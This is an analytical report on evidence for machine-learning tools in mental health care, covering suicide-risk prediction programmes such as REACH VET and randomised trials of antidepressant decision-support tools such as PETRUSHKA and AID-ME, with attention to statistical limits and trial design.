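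Clinicians reported on 175 forms that the predictions had helped them try to prevent a crisis. Nobody can tell how many of those crises would have happened if clinicians hadn't used the predictions, because the study had no control group. Garriga and colleagues argue that finding out would have required clinicians to ignore the predictions, which would have been unethical. But researchers could give lists to randomly chosen teams while other teams continued with usual care.

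The lists may also be least reliable for patients with whom staff have lost contact. The model's AUC fell from 0.797 overall to 0.617 for people with no new information in their records for at least a year. The AUC was also 7% lower for Black patients than for White patients, and the researchers did not establish why.

Some of the researchers worked for Koa Health, which developed the model. In *Koa Health's Groundbreaking machine learning algorithm accurately predicts mental health crises*, the company describes the results as outstanding, although there was no control group. The researchers later reported in *Predicting mental health crises… will it work for MY patients?* that they had successfully transferred the model to a private provider in the United States, which is evidence of its accuracy in a new place but not of its effect on patients.

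*Implementation strategies for digital relapse prevention in schizophrenia* describes a more recent trial, ILIA, that does measure an effect on patients. Patients answer questions in an app every week, and if the software detects a higher risk of relapse, it alerts the patient and the clinician. The main outcome is the number of returns to a psychiatric hospital over 12 months, compared with usual treatment alone. The trial enrolled 115 people between September 2024 and July 2025, so it can detect only a large benefit. If 30% of patients on usual treatment returned to hospital, a trial of this size could reliably detect a fall to 10% but would probably miss a fall to 20%.

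### The effect of a national programme

The VA's programme, REACH VET, has by far the most data on patient outcomes. Its first model used 61 variables from health records, such as earlier attempts, diagnoses and medicines, to estimate each patient's risk of dying by suicide within 30 days. The programme flags the 0.1% of patients at each VA facility with the highest estimated risk. A coordinator then notifies a clinician, who reviews the patient's care, considers what to add and contacts the patient.

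In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) compared this model's predictions with outcomes in five months of 2018. The table gives monthly averages.

| Outcome within 30 days | Among all 6.28 million patients | Among the 6,276 flagged | Positive predictive value | Share of cases not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 179 | 3.4 | 0.05% | 98.1% |
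| Suicide attempt or suicide | 2,236 | 325 | 5.2% | 85.5% |

The model identified a group at unusually high risk, with a suicide rate 19 times that of other patients. But even a perfect model would have a positive predictive value below 3% for suicide if it flagged 6,276 people in a month when 179 died by suicide. Harris and colleagues call patients who weren't flagged "lower risk" rather than "low risk" because some are still in great danger. The programme was already running in 2018 and may have prevented some attempts among flagged patients, which would make the model look less accurate, but they think this effect was small.

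Many patients enter the top risk group because of a recent crisis, and their risk tends to fall afterwards even without extra help, so comparing them before and after a flag can't by itself show whether the programme helped. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) therefore also includes patients the model would have flagged before the programme began, and patients just below the cutoff in both periods. The table shows how the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt changed from the six months before they entered a risk group to the six months after.

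| Period | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

The share fell in all four groups, as expected, but the top group's extra fall was 2 percentage points larger during the programme. Adjusting for age and sex raised this estimate to 5 points, the figure McCarthy and colleagues emphasise. Both estimates are statistically significant, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because adjusting for two characteristics more than doubled the estimate, and the groups' trends already differed slightly before patients entered the groups.

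Flagged patients also completed slightly more appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions. More of them made a new safety plan, which sets out what they will do and whom they will call in a crisis.

REACH VET has no demonstrated effect on deaths. The latest evaluation, *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025), extended the follow-up to 24 months. Before the programme, the 12-month suicide rate in the top group was 1.34 times the rate in the group just below. During the programme, the ratio was 1.68. If REACH VET had prevented suicides, this gap should have narrowed. The second ratio is 1.25 times the first, with a plausible range of 0.94 to 1.67, so the apparent widening could be due to chance.

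Over 24 months, the corresponding result was 0.92, with a range of 0.68 to 1.24, which is compatible with anything from about a third fewer suicides to about a quarter more. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over 12 months. They suggest that the programme may work less well for men or for people who use more lethal methods, which could explain why attempts fell without a detectable fall in deaths.

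A programme limited to so few patients could hardly change the total number of suicides. Even if it had prevented every suicide among the patients flagged in an average month of 2018, deaths would have fallen only from 179 to about 176. Its designers estimate that the 5% of patients at highest risk account for 24% of suicides. Flagging all of them would mean reviewing about 314,000 people a month, 50 times as many. Yet researchers have rarely studied the patients in lower-risk groups, according to *characterizing veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high suicide risk*.

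These evaluations all concern the first model, which the VA replaced in June 2025 with REACH VET 2.0. The new model uses 650 predictors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* reports that it identifies more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk (2025)* reports that critics had objected to the programme's treatment of women. It also reports that the programme has flagged more than 130,000 veterans since 2017 and that Congress has encouraged the VA to use such models. Better predictions may make the programme more effective, but a new evaluation is needed to find out.

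### Prompting an assessment or deciding who gets care

A 2025 meta-analysis by Spittal and colleagues in PLOS Medicine concluded that machine learning models for predicting suicide and self-harm are not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who should have treatment. In its 2022 guideline for England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) also advises clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide whom to treat after self-harm, and asks them to focus on what the person needs.

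The numbers for rare outcomes support this advice. A score can be too inaccurate to justify refusing care and still be useful for starting a conversation. In the example of 100,000 patients, a clinic that offered help only to flagged patients would turn away 250 people who go on to attempt suicide. If it used flags only to add assessments to its usual care, those 250 people would get the same care as before.

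Ordinary screening also misses many people. Clinics often use a depression questionnaire whose ninth question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. If the patient denies such thoughts, the usual process may end there, according to the stepped-wedge trial's protocol. Yet McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that 72% of suicides in VA data were among patients who had screened negative on that question. A score based on past attempts and admissions can prompt a clinician to look further when a patient answers no. Walsh and colleagues also cite research in which a model and face-to-face screening together predicted risk better than either alone.

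A fuller assessment gives a clinician information that the model lacks. Michigan Medicine's *VA research identifies risk factors that could help prevent veteran suicide* describes a study of the comprehensive risk evaluations that VA clinicians carry out in person. Most patients who later died by suicide had been in a high-risk category, though some had not. This doesn't prove that clinicians are better than REACH VET at finding people at risk, because they evaluate only selected patients, often after a warning sign.

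The objection from Spittal's meta-analysis still applies to prompts, because staff time is limited. If staff take the 871 hours of conversations in the earlier example from the care of people who have already asked for help, the alerts could do more harm than good. The case for prompts is strongest where nobody routinely asks about suicide and a short assessment can lead to support. An alert adds little in a clinic that already assesses everyone or has no treatment to offer.

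### Alert fatigue and design

Clinicians who see many alerts that lead to nothing may start to dismiss them without reading them, which is called alert fatigue. If alerts have a positive predictive value of 5%, a clinician would see on average 19 false alarms for each true one. Research that Walsh and colleagues cite suggests that clinicians prefer passive alerts, even though they know they may overlook them.

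The Vanderbilt trial can't show how quickly alert fatigue sets in, because its 71 clinicians saw only 289 interruptive alerts in six months, about four each. A clinician who sees four in one morning may respond very differently.

Fatigue affects the choice of threshold, because a lower threshold can create more work yet reach fewer of the people who will attempt suicide. Suppose a high threshold flags 2,000 of the 100,000 patients, including 150 who will attempt suicide. Clinicians assess 80% of those flagged, so they carry out 1,600 assessments and reach 120 of the people who will attempt suicide. A lower threshold flags 5,225 patients, including 250 who will attempt suicide, but clinicians now dismiss most alerts and assess only 40%. If they dismiss alerts more or less at random, they carry out 2,090 assessments and reach only 100 of the people who will attempt suicide.

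Hiding alerts about known risks would reduce the number of alerts without changing the threshold. In Birmingham, this could have removed most of the names from the lists. But the clinicians there chose to keep listing patients they were already monitoring, perhaps because a known risk can still get worse. A compromise would be to pause a patient's alerts for 30 days after an assessment unless the record shows something new, such as an overdose.

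The timing of an alert determines how the clinician can respond. The Vanderbilt software calculated Anna's risk at check-in, so her neurologist could ask about suicide during the appointment. If the alert had come after she left, someone would have had to phone her. A fortnightly or monthly list doesn't interrupt anyone and gives a team time to plan, but a patient's risk can change before anyone reads the list.

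Clinicians are also more likely to act if the system requires a response. The passive alert at Vanderbilt required none. REACH VET requires several steps, and the VA tracks whether staff complete them. McCarthy's figures show how completion rates changed after the national launch.

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
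| Clinician reviewed the patient's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Someone tried to contact the patient | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Attempts at contact that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |

Staff training and experience probably contributed to the rise, so the requirement may not account for all of it. A completed step also doesn't show how careful the review was. A busy clinician has a reason to dismiss an alert if dismissing it takes one click and assessing the patient takes ten minutes plus a form, but may click "will assess" and move on if dismissal requires a long explanation.

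Choosing from a short list of reasons, such as "already assessed this week" or "patient too unwell to answer today", would take clinicians little time. At Vanderbilt, clinicians could leave comments but did so for only 40 of 596 visits. In four of those comments, they said the alert was inappropriate for the patient.

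## Trials of tools for assessment and treatment choice

An alert prompts a clinician to assess a patient, and any benefit depends on what happens afterwards. A tool that helps choose a drug affects treatment more directly, and researchers can follow patients to see whether they do better. The strongest evidence so far comes from a trial of PETRUSHKA, the tool that ranks antidepressants for Anna and her doctor.

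### How PETRUSHKA personalises its ranking

PETRUSHKA compares up to 16 antidepressants. For each one, it converts its predictions of symptom relief, staying on the drug and side effects into values between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and averages the three. The patient's preferences determine which side effects count toward the average. The values below are invented. A value of 0.90 for nausea means a low risk of nausea.

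| | Symptom relief | Staying on the drug | Nausea | Weight gain | Score if only nausea matters | Score if only weight gain matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.73** | 0.53 |
| Drug Y | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.53 | **0.70** |

Drug X ranks first if Anna mainly wants to avoid nausea, and drug Y ranks first if she is more worried about gaining weight, even though the predictions are the same in both cases.

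Ostinelli and colleagues estimate a patient's chance of stopping each drug early by adjusting that patient's chance of stopping fluoxetine early with an odds ratio from earlier trials. The odds ratios are the same for every patient, so the predictions are less personal than they may appear. Suppose one drug has an odds ratio of 0.8 and another 1.2. A patient with a 10% chance of stopping fluoxetine would have chances of 8% and 12% on these drugs, and a patient with a 40% chance would have 35% and 44%. The gap is wider for the second patient, but both patients are less likely to stop the first drug early.

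The side-effect predictions work the same way. Only the prediction of symptom relief can rank the drugs differently for different patients, based on their age, sex, severity and particular symptoms. Much of the difference between two patients' rankings may therefore come from their preferences and the drugs their doctors have excluded.

The developers treat the three outcomes as independent, but people often stop a drug because of its side effects. A drug that causes severe nausea can therefore lose points twice.

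The tool's prediction of how severe a patient's depression would be after eight weeks on fluoxetine was off by 4.56 points on average, apparently on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. This error doesn't affect how the tool ranks the drugs, because the tool adds each drug's expected difference to the same starting figure, but errors in those differences can change the ranking.

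Anna could not see such errors. Ostinelli and colleagues describe no ranges around the dots and percentages on her screen, so two nearly tied drugs could look like a clear first and second choice. The developers had discussed with a group of patients how to communicate uncertainty about harms.

The tool reveals a drug's name only after someone has selected it, so a doctor who usually prescribes sertraline can't simply look for it among the three. This may make it easier to accept an unfamiliar drug.

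### What the PETRUSHKA trial found

Andrea Cipriani, the Oxford psychiatrist who led the project, and his colleagues published the trial in JAMA in March 2026. They randomly assigned 540 adults with depression at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to PETRUSHKA (271 people) or usual care (269), in which doctors chose the drug without the tool. According to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN register (2022), people who had taken an antidepressant in the previous four weeks could not take part. The trial also excluded people who needed urgent care or had ever been diagnosed with conditions such as PTSD, bipolar disorder or a substance use disorder. Social anxiety was not an excluded diagnosis, so Anna could have taken part.

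| Outcome | PETRUSHKA | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinued the prescribed drug by 8 weeks | 41 of 241 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |
| Discontinued it because of side effects | 22 of 241 (9%) | 39 of 252 (16%) |
| Average depression score (PHQ-9) at 24 weeks | 7.1 (129 people) | 9.2 (129 people) |
| Average anxiety score (GAD-7) at 24 weeks | 4.6 (133 people) | 5.8 (126 people) |

The main outcome was stopping the antidepressant by eight weeks. After adjustment, the risk with PETRUSHKA was 0.62 times the risk with usual care (plausible range 0.44 to 0.88). The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* describes this as a reduction of around 40%. About 10 more patients in every 100 stayed on their drug with PETRUSHKA than with usual care, and about 6 of those 10 are explained by fewer patients stopping because of side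 effects.

Tomlinson, Furukawa and colleagues (2019) chose this outcome in the trial's original protocol, *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression*, because it combines patients' and clinicians' judgements of whether a drug works and is tolerable. But it counts a patient who stays on a useless drug as a success and one who sensibly changes to a better drug as a failure. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that 15 people in the PETRUSHKA group and 27 in usual care had switched drugs by eight weeks.

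At that point the two groups had similar depression and anxiety scores. At 24 weeks, however, the PETRUSHKA group's depression score was 1.92 points lower after adjustment, with a plausible range of 0.78 to 3.06.

### Unblinded patients and missing scores

Patients and doctors knew who was using PETRUSHKA, which Tomlinson and colleagues thought unavoidable because both enter their preferences into the tool. This knowledge could have affected the main outcome. A patient who helped choose a drug may put up with two weeks of nausea that would have made her stop a drug her doctor had picked, and her doctor may be slower to suggest a change.

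Patients rated their own depression and anxiety, so knowing about the tool could also have influenced those scores. *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that assessors who did not know which group patients were in found no significant difference in symptoms at 8 or 24 weeks. This makes the evidence that the tool improved symptoms much weaker than the evidence that patients stayed on their drugs. The patients' answers may still have been unbiased, because assessors and questionnaires can detect different changes.

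Missing scores are a further problem. The depression results at 24 weeks cover only 48% of the people in each group, and equal numbers of missing people don't make the comparison fair. Suppose each group has 100 patients, of whom 50 have recovered and score 4 and 50 are still ill and score 14. The true average is 9 in both groups. In each group, 48 people answer the questionnaire:

| Who answers | Recovered | Still ill | Average score |
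|---|---|---|---|
| PETRUSHKA | 33 | 15 | 7.1 |
| Usual care | 23 | 25 | 9.2 |

In this example the tool has no effect, yet the averages are the same as those the trial found. That could happen if recovered patients were more willing to report back when they had used the tool. Nothing suggests that it did happen, but the trial can't rule it out. Tomlinson and colleagues planned to allow for missing scores with a statistical model that uses patients' earlier answers, but such a model can't fully correct for people who stop answering because of how they have felt since their last answers.

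The main outcome is less vulnerable. The analysis left out 30 people from the PETRUSHKA group and 17 from usual care, some of whom had proved ineligible. If all 47 had stopped taking their drug, 26% of the PETRUSHKA group and 32% of the usual care group would have stopped, a smaller difference but still in PETRUSHKA's favour.

### Prediction, preference or conversation

The two groups mostly took different antidepressants. Doctors in usual care prescribed sertraline to 52% of patients, citalopram to 15% and fluoxetine to 9%. In the PETRUSHKA group, 29% took mirtazapine, 28% escitalopram and 24% vortioxetine. So doctors and patients acted on the tool's advice, unlike the clinicians in the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, who ignored most of the advice about antidepressants.

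The shift towards mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine may itself explain the benefit. If these drugs are easier to tolerate on average, a printed list of them might have helped as much as the software, but the trial did not compare PETRUSHKA with such a list.

Considering patients' preferences may have helped too. A patient who is very worried about weight gain is likely to stop taking a drug that causes it, and a clinician can learn about that worry by asking, without a prediction model. The consultation itself may also have mattered. The University of Oxford says the tool takes three minutes to use, but even a short discussion of side effects may prepare patients for them.

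Cipriani acknowledges in HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* that the trial can't separate better drug matching from shared decision-making. He says that this would take a much larger trial with a different design, such as a factorial trial, which varies two parts of a treatment independently. Here is one way to do it:

| Group | Predictions | Side-effect preferences |
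|---|---|---|
| A | Averages for all patients | Collected but not used |
| B | The patient's own | Collected but not used |
| C | Averages for all patients | Used in the ranking |
| D | The patient's own | Used in the ranking |

Everyone would answer the same questions and see the same kind of screen, so neither patients nor doctors would need to know which group they were in. Personal predictions would be useful if B did better than A, and using preferences would be useful if C did. Comparing A with a fifth group that received usual care would show whether even A helps, through its choice of drugs or the conversation it starts. Patients would have to agree beforehand that the software might ignore their preferences. Cipriani's team is planning a double-blind study of this question.

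The trial also did not settle which patients benefit. In primary care, 36 of 226 patients (16%) in the PETRUSHKA group discontinued their drug, compared with 66 of 234 (28%) in usual care. Psychiatric Times reports no significant difference between the groups among patients treated by psychiatrists. Gregory Simon, who wrote an editorial on the trial, suggests that psychiatrists already know more about the newer drugs, and that patients who see a specialist may be more motivated to continue treatment.

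The difference may be due to chance, although these explanations are plausible. Subtracting the primary care patients from the totals leaves only 33 people. Of these, 5 of the 15 treated with the tool discontinued their drug, compared with 3 of the 18 treated without it. That is too few people to show whether PETRUSHKA helps psychiatrists.

Cipriani's group both developed and tested the tool, so a trial by other researchers would be valuable. In an interview with HCPLive (2026), Cipriani warned against automatically trusting any such tool, because its predictions may not hold for people outside the data used to build it.

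### The Aifred studies

Software from Aifred Health, a company in Montreal, estimates a patient's probability of remission on each of eight antidepressants and two combinations, using the model with an AUC of 0.65 mentioned earlier. The software also guides doctors through Canadian treatment guidelines and charts patients' questionnaire scores over time.

In *Evaluating the Clinical Feasibility of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered, Web-Based Clinical Decision Support*, Popescu, Golden and colleagues (2021) tested whether an AI decision support tool was practical to use. Seven doctors and 17 patients took part during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and 14 patients completed the study. Appointments averaged 19.5 minutes before the doctors had the tool, then 17.7 and 21.5 minutes at the two visits with it. The differences were not significant. This comparison included 13 patients,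 so it could have missed a small increase, but doctors had previously said that up to five extra minutes would be acceptable.

Five of the seven doctors and eight of the 13 patients said they trusted the system. The study did not measure reliance and had no control group.

In a later randomised trial, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) recruited 47 clinicians at nine sites in Canada and the United States and randomly gave 25 of them the software. The other 22 received patients' questionnaire results as documents. Both groups had training on the guidelines, and all patients could track their symptoms online. The control group therefore had better support than in usual care, which made it harder for the software to show a benefit.

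The researchers ran a cluster trial, randomising clinicians rather than patients, because doctors who had learned from the software might change how they treat all their patients. Of 74 eligible patients, 61 had the two depression ratings needed for the analysis. Remission was defined as a last score below 11 on a scale completed by trained raters who did not know the patients' groups.

| | With the software | Control |
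|---|---|---|
| Patients who entered the trial | 53 | 21 |
| Patients in the analysis | 42 | 19 |
| Remission | 12 (29%) | 0 |
| Symptoms at least halved | 17 (40%) | 3 (16%) |
| Completed 12 weeks, out of those who entered | 36 (68%) | 18 (86%) |

The difference in remission was statistically significant (p = 0.012). More patients dropped out of the software group, but this doesn't explain the result. If everyone missing from the analysis had not reached remission, the rates would be 12 of 53 in the software group and 0 of 21 in the other group, and p would still be about 0.015.

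The result depends far more on the fact that no one in the control group had a remission. If one of those 19 patients had, p would have been about 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and with two remissions it would have been about 0.19. Benrimoh and colleagues point out that about 10% of similar patients usually recover, which would mean about two of the 19. They argue that a larger trial would probably still have found a difference of about 20 percentage points. That may be true, but this trial can't establish it. The main test also treated patients as independent, although those with the same doctor may have similar results.

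Clinicians with the software recruited two and a half times as many patients as those in the control group. Clinicians knew which group they were in, so those with the software may have been more enthusiastic or have chosen different patients. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that greater motivation could have affected the quality of the treatment these clinicians gave.

Even if the software did help, the predictions may not be the reason. The researchers recorded what the clinicians in the software group opened at each visit:

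| Visit | Logged in | Opened the guideline steps | Opened the AI predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of treatment | 88% | 69% | 67% |
| Week 2 | 80% | 80% | 7% |
| Weeks 4 to 6 | 74% | 74% | 0% |
| Week 8 | 71% | 68% | 3% |
| Week 12 | 56% | 47% | 0% |

The software was meant to show its predictions only when treatment began, so the low figures later on were expected. The model could therefore influence the first choice of drug, while the guideline steps could influence doses and changes of treatment for three months. The model also tended to rank escitalopram first, so, as with PETRUSHKA, a simple rule about which drug to try first might have achieved some of the same benefit. The paper reports how often clinicians opened the predictions, but not how often they prescribed the top-ranked drug.

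The trial stopped early because funding ran out after pandemic delays. Thirteen of its authors were employees or shareholders of Aifred Health, including Benrimoh, who trained the clinicians in both groups and helped approve the statistical analysis plan. The blinded raters offer some protection against bias, but Benrimoh and colleagues call for a larger trial by independent investigators.

### Predicting response after treatment starts

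Most of the information about whether a drug will work may become available only once the patient takes it. PReDicT, a trial that Michael Browning and colleagues published in 2021, therefore made its predictions soon after patients started an antidepressant. Software predicted whether they would respond to the drug from a questionnaire and a computer task in which they identified emotions in faces. A doctor who learned that the drug was unlikely to work could change the treatment without waiting weeks.

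The trial randomised 913 patients in Europe. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by at least half in 55.9% of patients whose doctors had the predictions and in 51.8% of those in usual care. The difference could be due to chance, so the trial did not achieve its main aim. Some secondary results, including anxiety at eight weeks, favoured the predictions.

PReDicT had far more patients than AID-ME, so its modest result is a reason to temper hopes for such tools, though it doesn't show that prediction is useless. A prediction helps only if it is right, the doctor acts on it, and the new treatment works better than the old one. If the software correctly identifies 60% of the patients who won't respond, doctors change treatment for half of these, and a third of those then recover, only 10% of the original non-responders benefit.

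### Limbic Access and the quality of assessments

None of these trials tested help with diagnosis. Limbic Access, which some NHS Talking Therapies services use, gives clinicians a report on a patient's likely problems and risk before the assessment. The study by Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues links the tool to clinicians' resilience and preparedness. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the tool.

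Being prepared can help an assessor. If Anna's questionnaire scores are already on the screen, the assessor can spend more of the appointment on how her fear of meetings began. But a clinician can also feel well prepared by an inaccurate report, so asking clinicians how prepared they felt doesn't show whether the report was accurate.

Researchers could test whether the reports improve diagnosis by withholding them for a random half of patients. A second clinician who had not seen any report would then conduct a structured interview to provide the reference diagnosis. Researchers independent of the company do not seem to have published such a trial.

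### Comparing the trials

The table compares the PETRUSHKA and Aifred studies, including what they can reveal about uncertainty and reliance.

| | PETRUSHKA | Aifred feasibility study | AID-ME |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool predicted | Symptoms, discontinuation and side effects for each drug | Remission on each drug | Remission on each drug |
| Uncertainty shown | Dots and percentages, with no ranges described | Percentages, with no ranges described | Percentages, with no ranges described |
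| Reliance measured | No, though the drugs prescribed differed greatly between groups | No, only stated trust and use of the software | No, only use of the software |
| Patient outcome | More patients stayed on their drug; uncertain effect on symptoms | Not designed to test one | More remissions, in a small sample |
| Main weakness | Patients knew their group, and many later scores are missing | 14 patients completed it, with no control group | 61 patients, and no remission in the control group |

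PETRUSHKA's researchers could probably still measure reliance. According to Ostinelli and colleagues, the system records the final treatment decision and how people use the screen. The researchers could use these records to check how often patients and doctors chose the top-ranked drug, and whether they chose it more often when it had many more dots than the next. Neither the protocol nor the trial's registration lists reliance as an outcome.

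### A trial of uncertainty displays

Comparing a tool with usual care can't show whether displaying uncertainty helps, because the two groups differ in many other ways. To isolate the effect of the display, researchers would have to give both groups the same model, recommendations and explanations, and show the uncertainty to only one group.

Diagnosis would be a good place for trials to start, because a structured interview can provide a reference answer. Treatment choice is harder to test because nobody can observe how a patient would have done on a different drug. If clinicians recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the tool's advice, researchers could measure both too much and too little trust in the tool.

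Trials need to measure both overtrust and undertrust, because a display that made clinicians reject every recommendation more often would reduce overtrust but increase undertrust by just as much. A third group of clinicians could see the same general warning with every prediction, such as "this result may be wrong". If the warning worked as well as the uncertainty display, the benefit would come from general caution rather than from information about the particular patient.

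One reason to randomise clinicians rather than patients is that clinicians who had learned from the display might remain more cautious without it. The trial could avoid the imbalance in AID-ME by including every eligible patient at each clinic, so that clinicians did not decide whom to recruit.

Such a trial would be large, but a national programme such as NHS Talking Therapies could recruit enough patients. Suppose clinicians accept half of all wrong advice without the display and 40% with it. Researchers would need about 385 cases of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the tool is wrong about one patient in five, they would need about 1,900 patients per group, and more if patients with the same clinician tend to have similar results.

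Any effect of an uncertainty display on treatment outcomes would be much harder to detect. According to PETRUSHKA's protocol, 248 patients per group would be enough to detect a fall in discontinuation from 25% to 15%. The display would change the choice of drug only for some patients, perhaps those whose top two drugs were almost tied. If it changed the drug for one patient in five and lowered their risk of discontinuation from 25% to 15%, the overall rate would fall only from 25% to 23%. Detecting that difference would take more than 7,000 patients per group.
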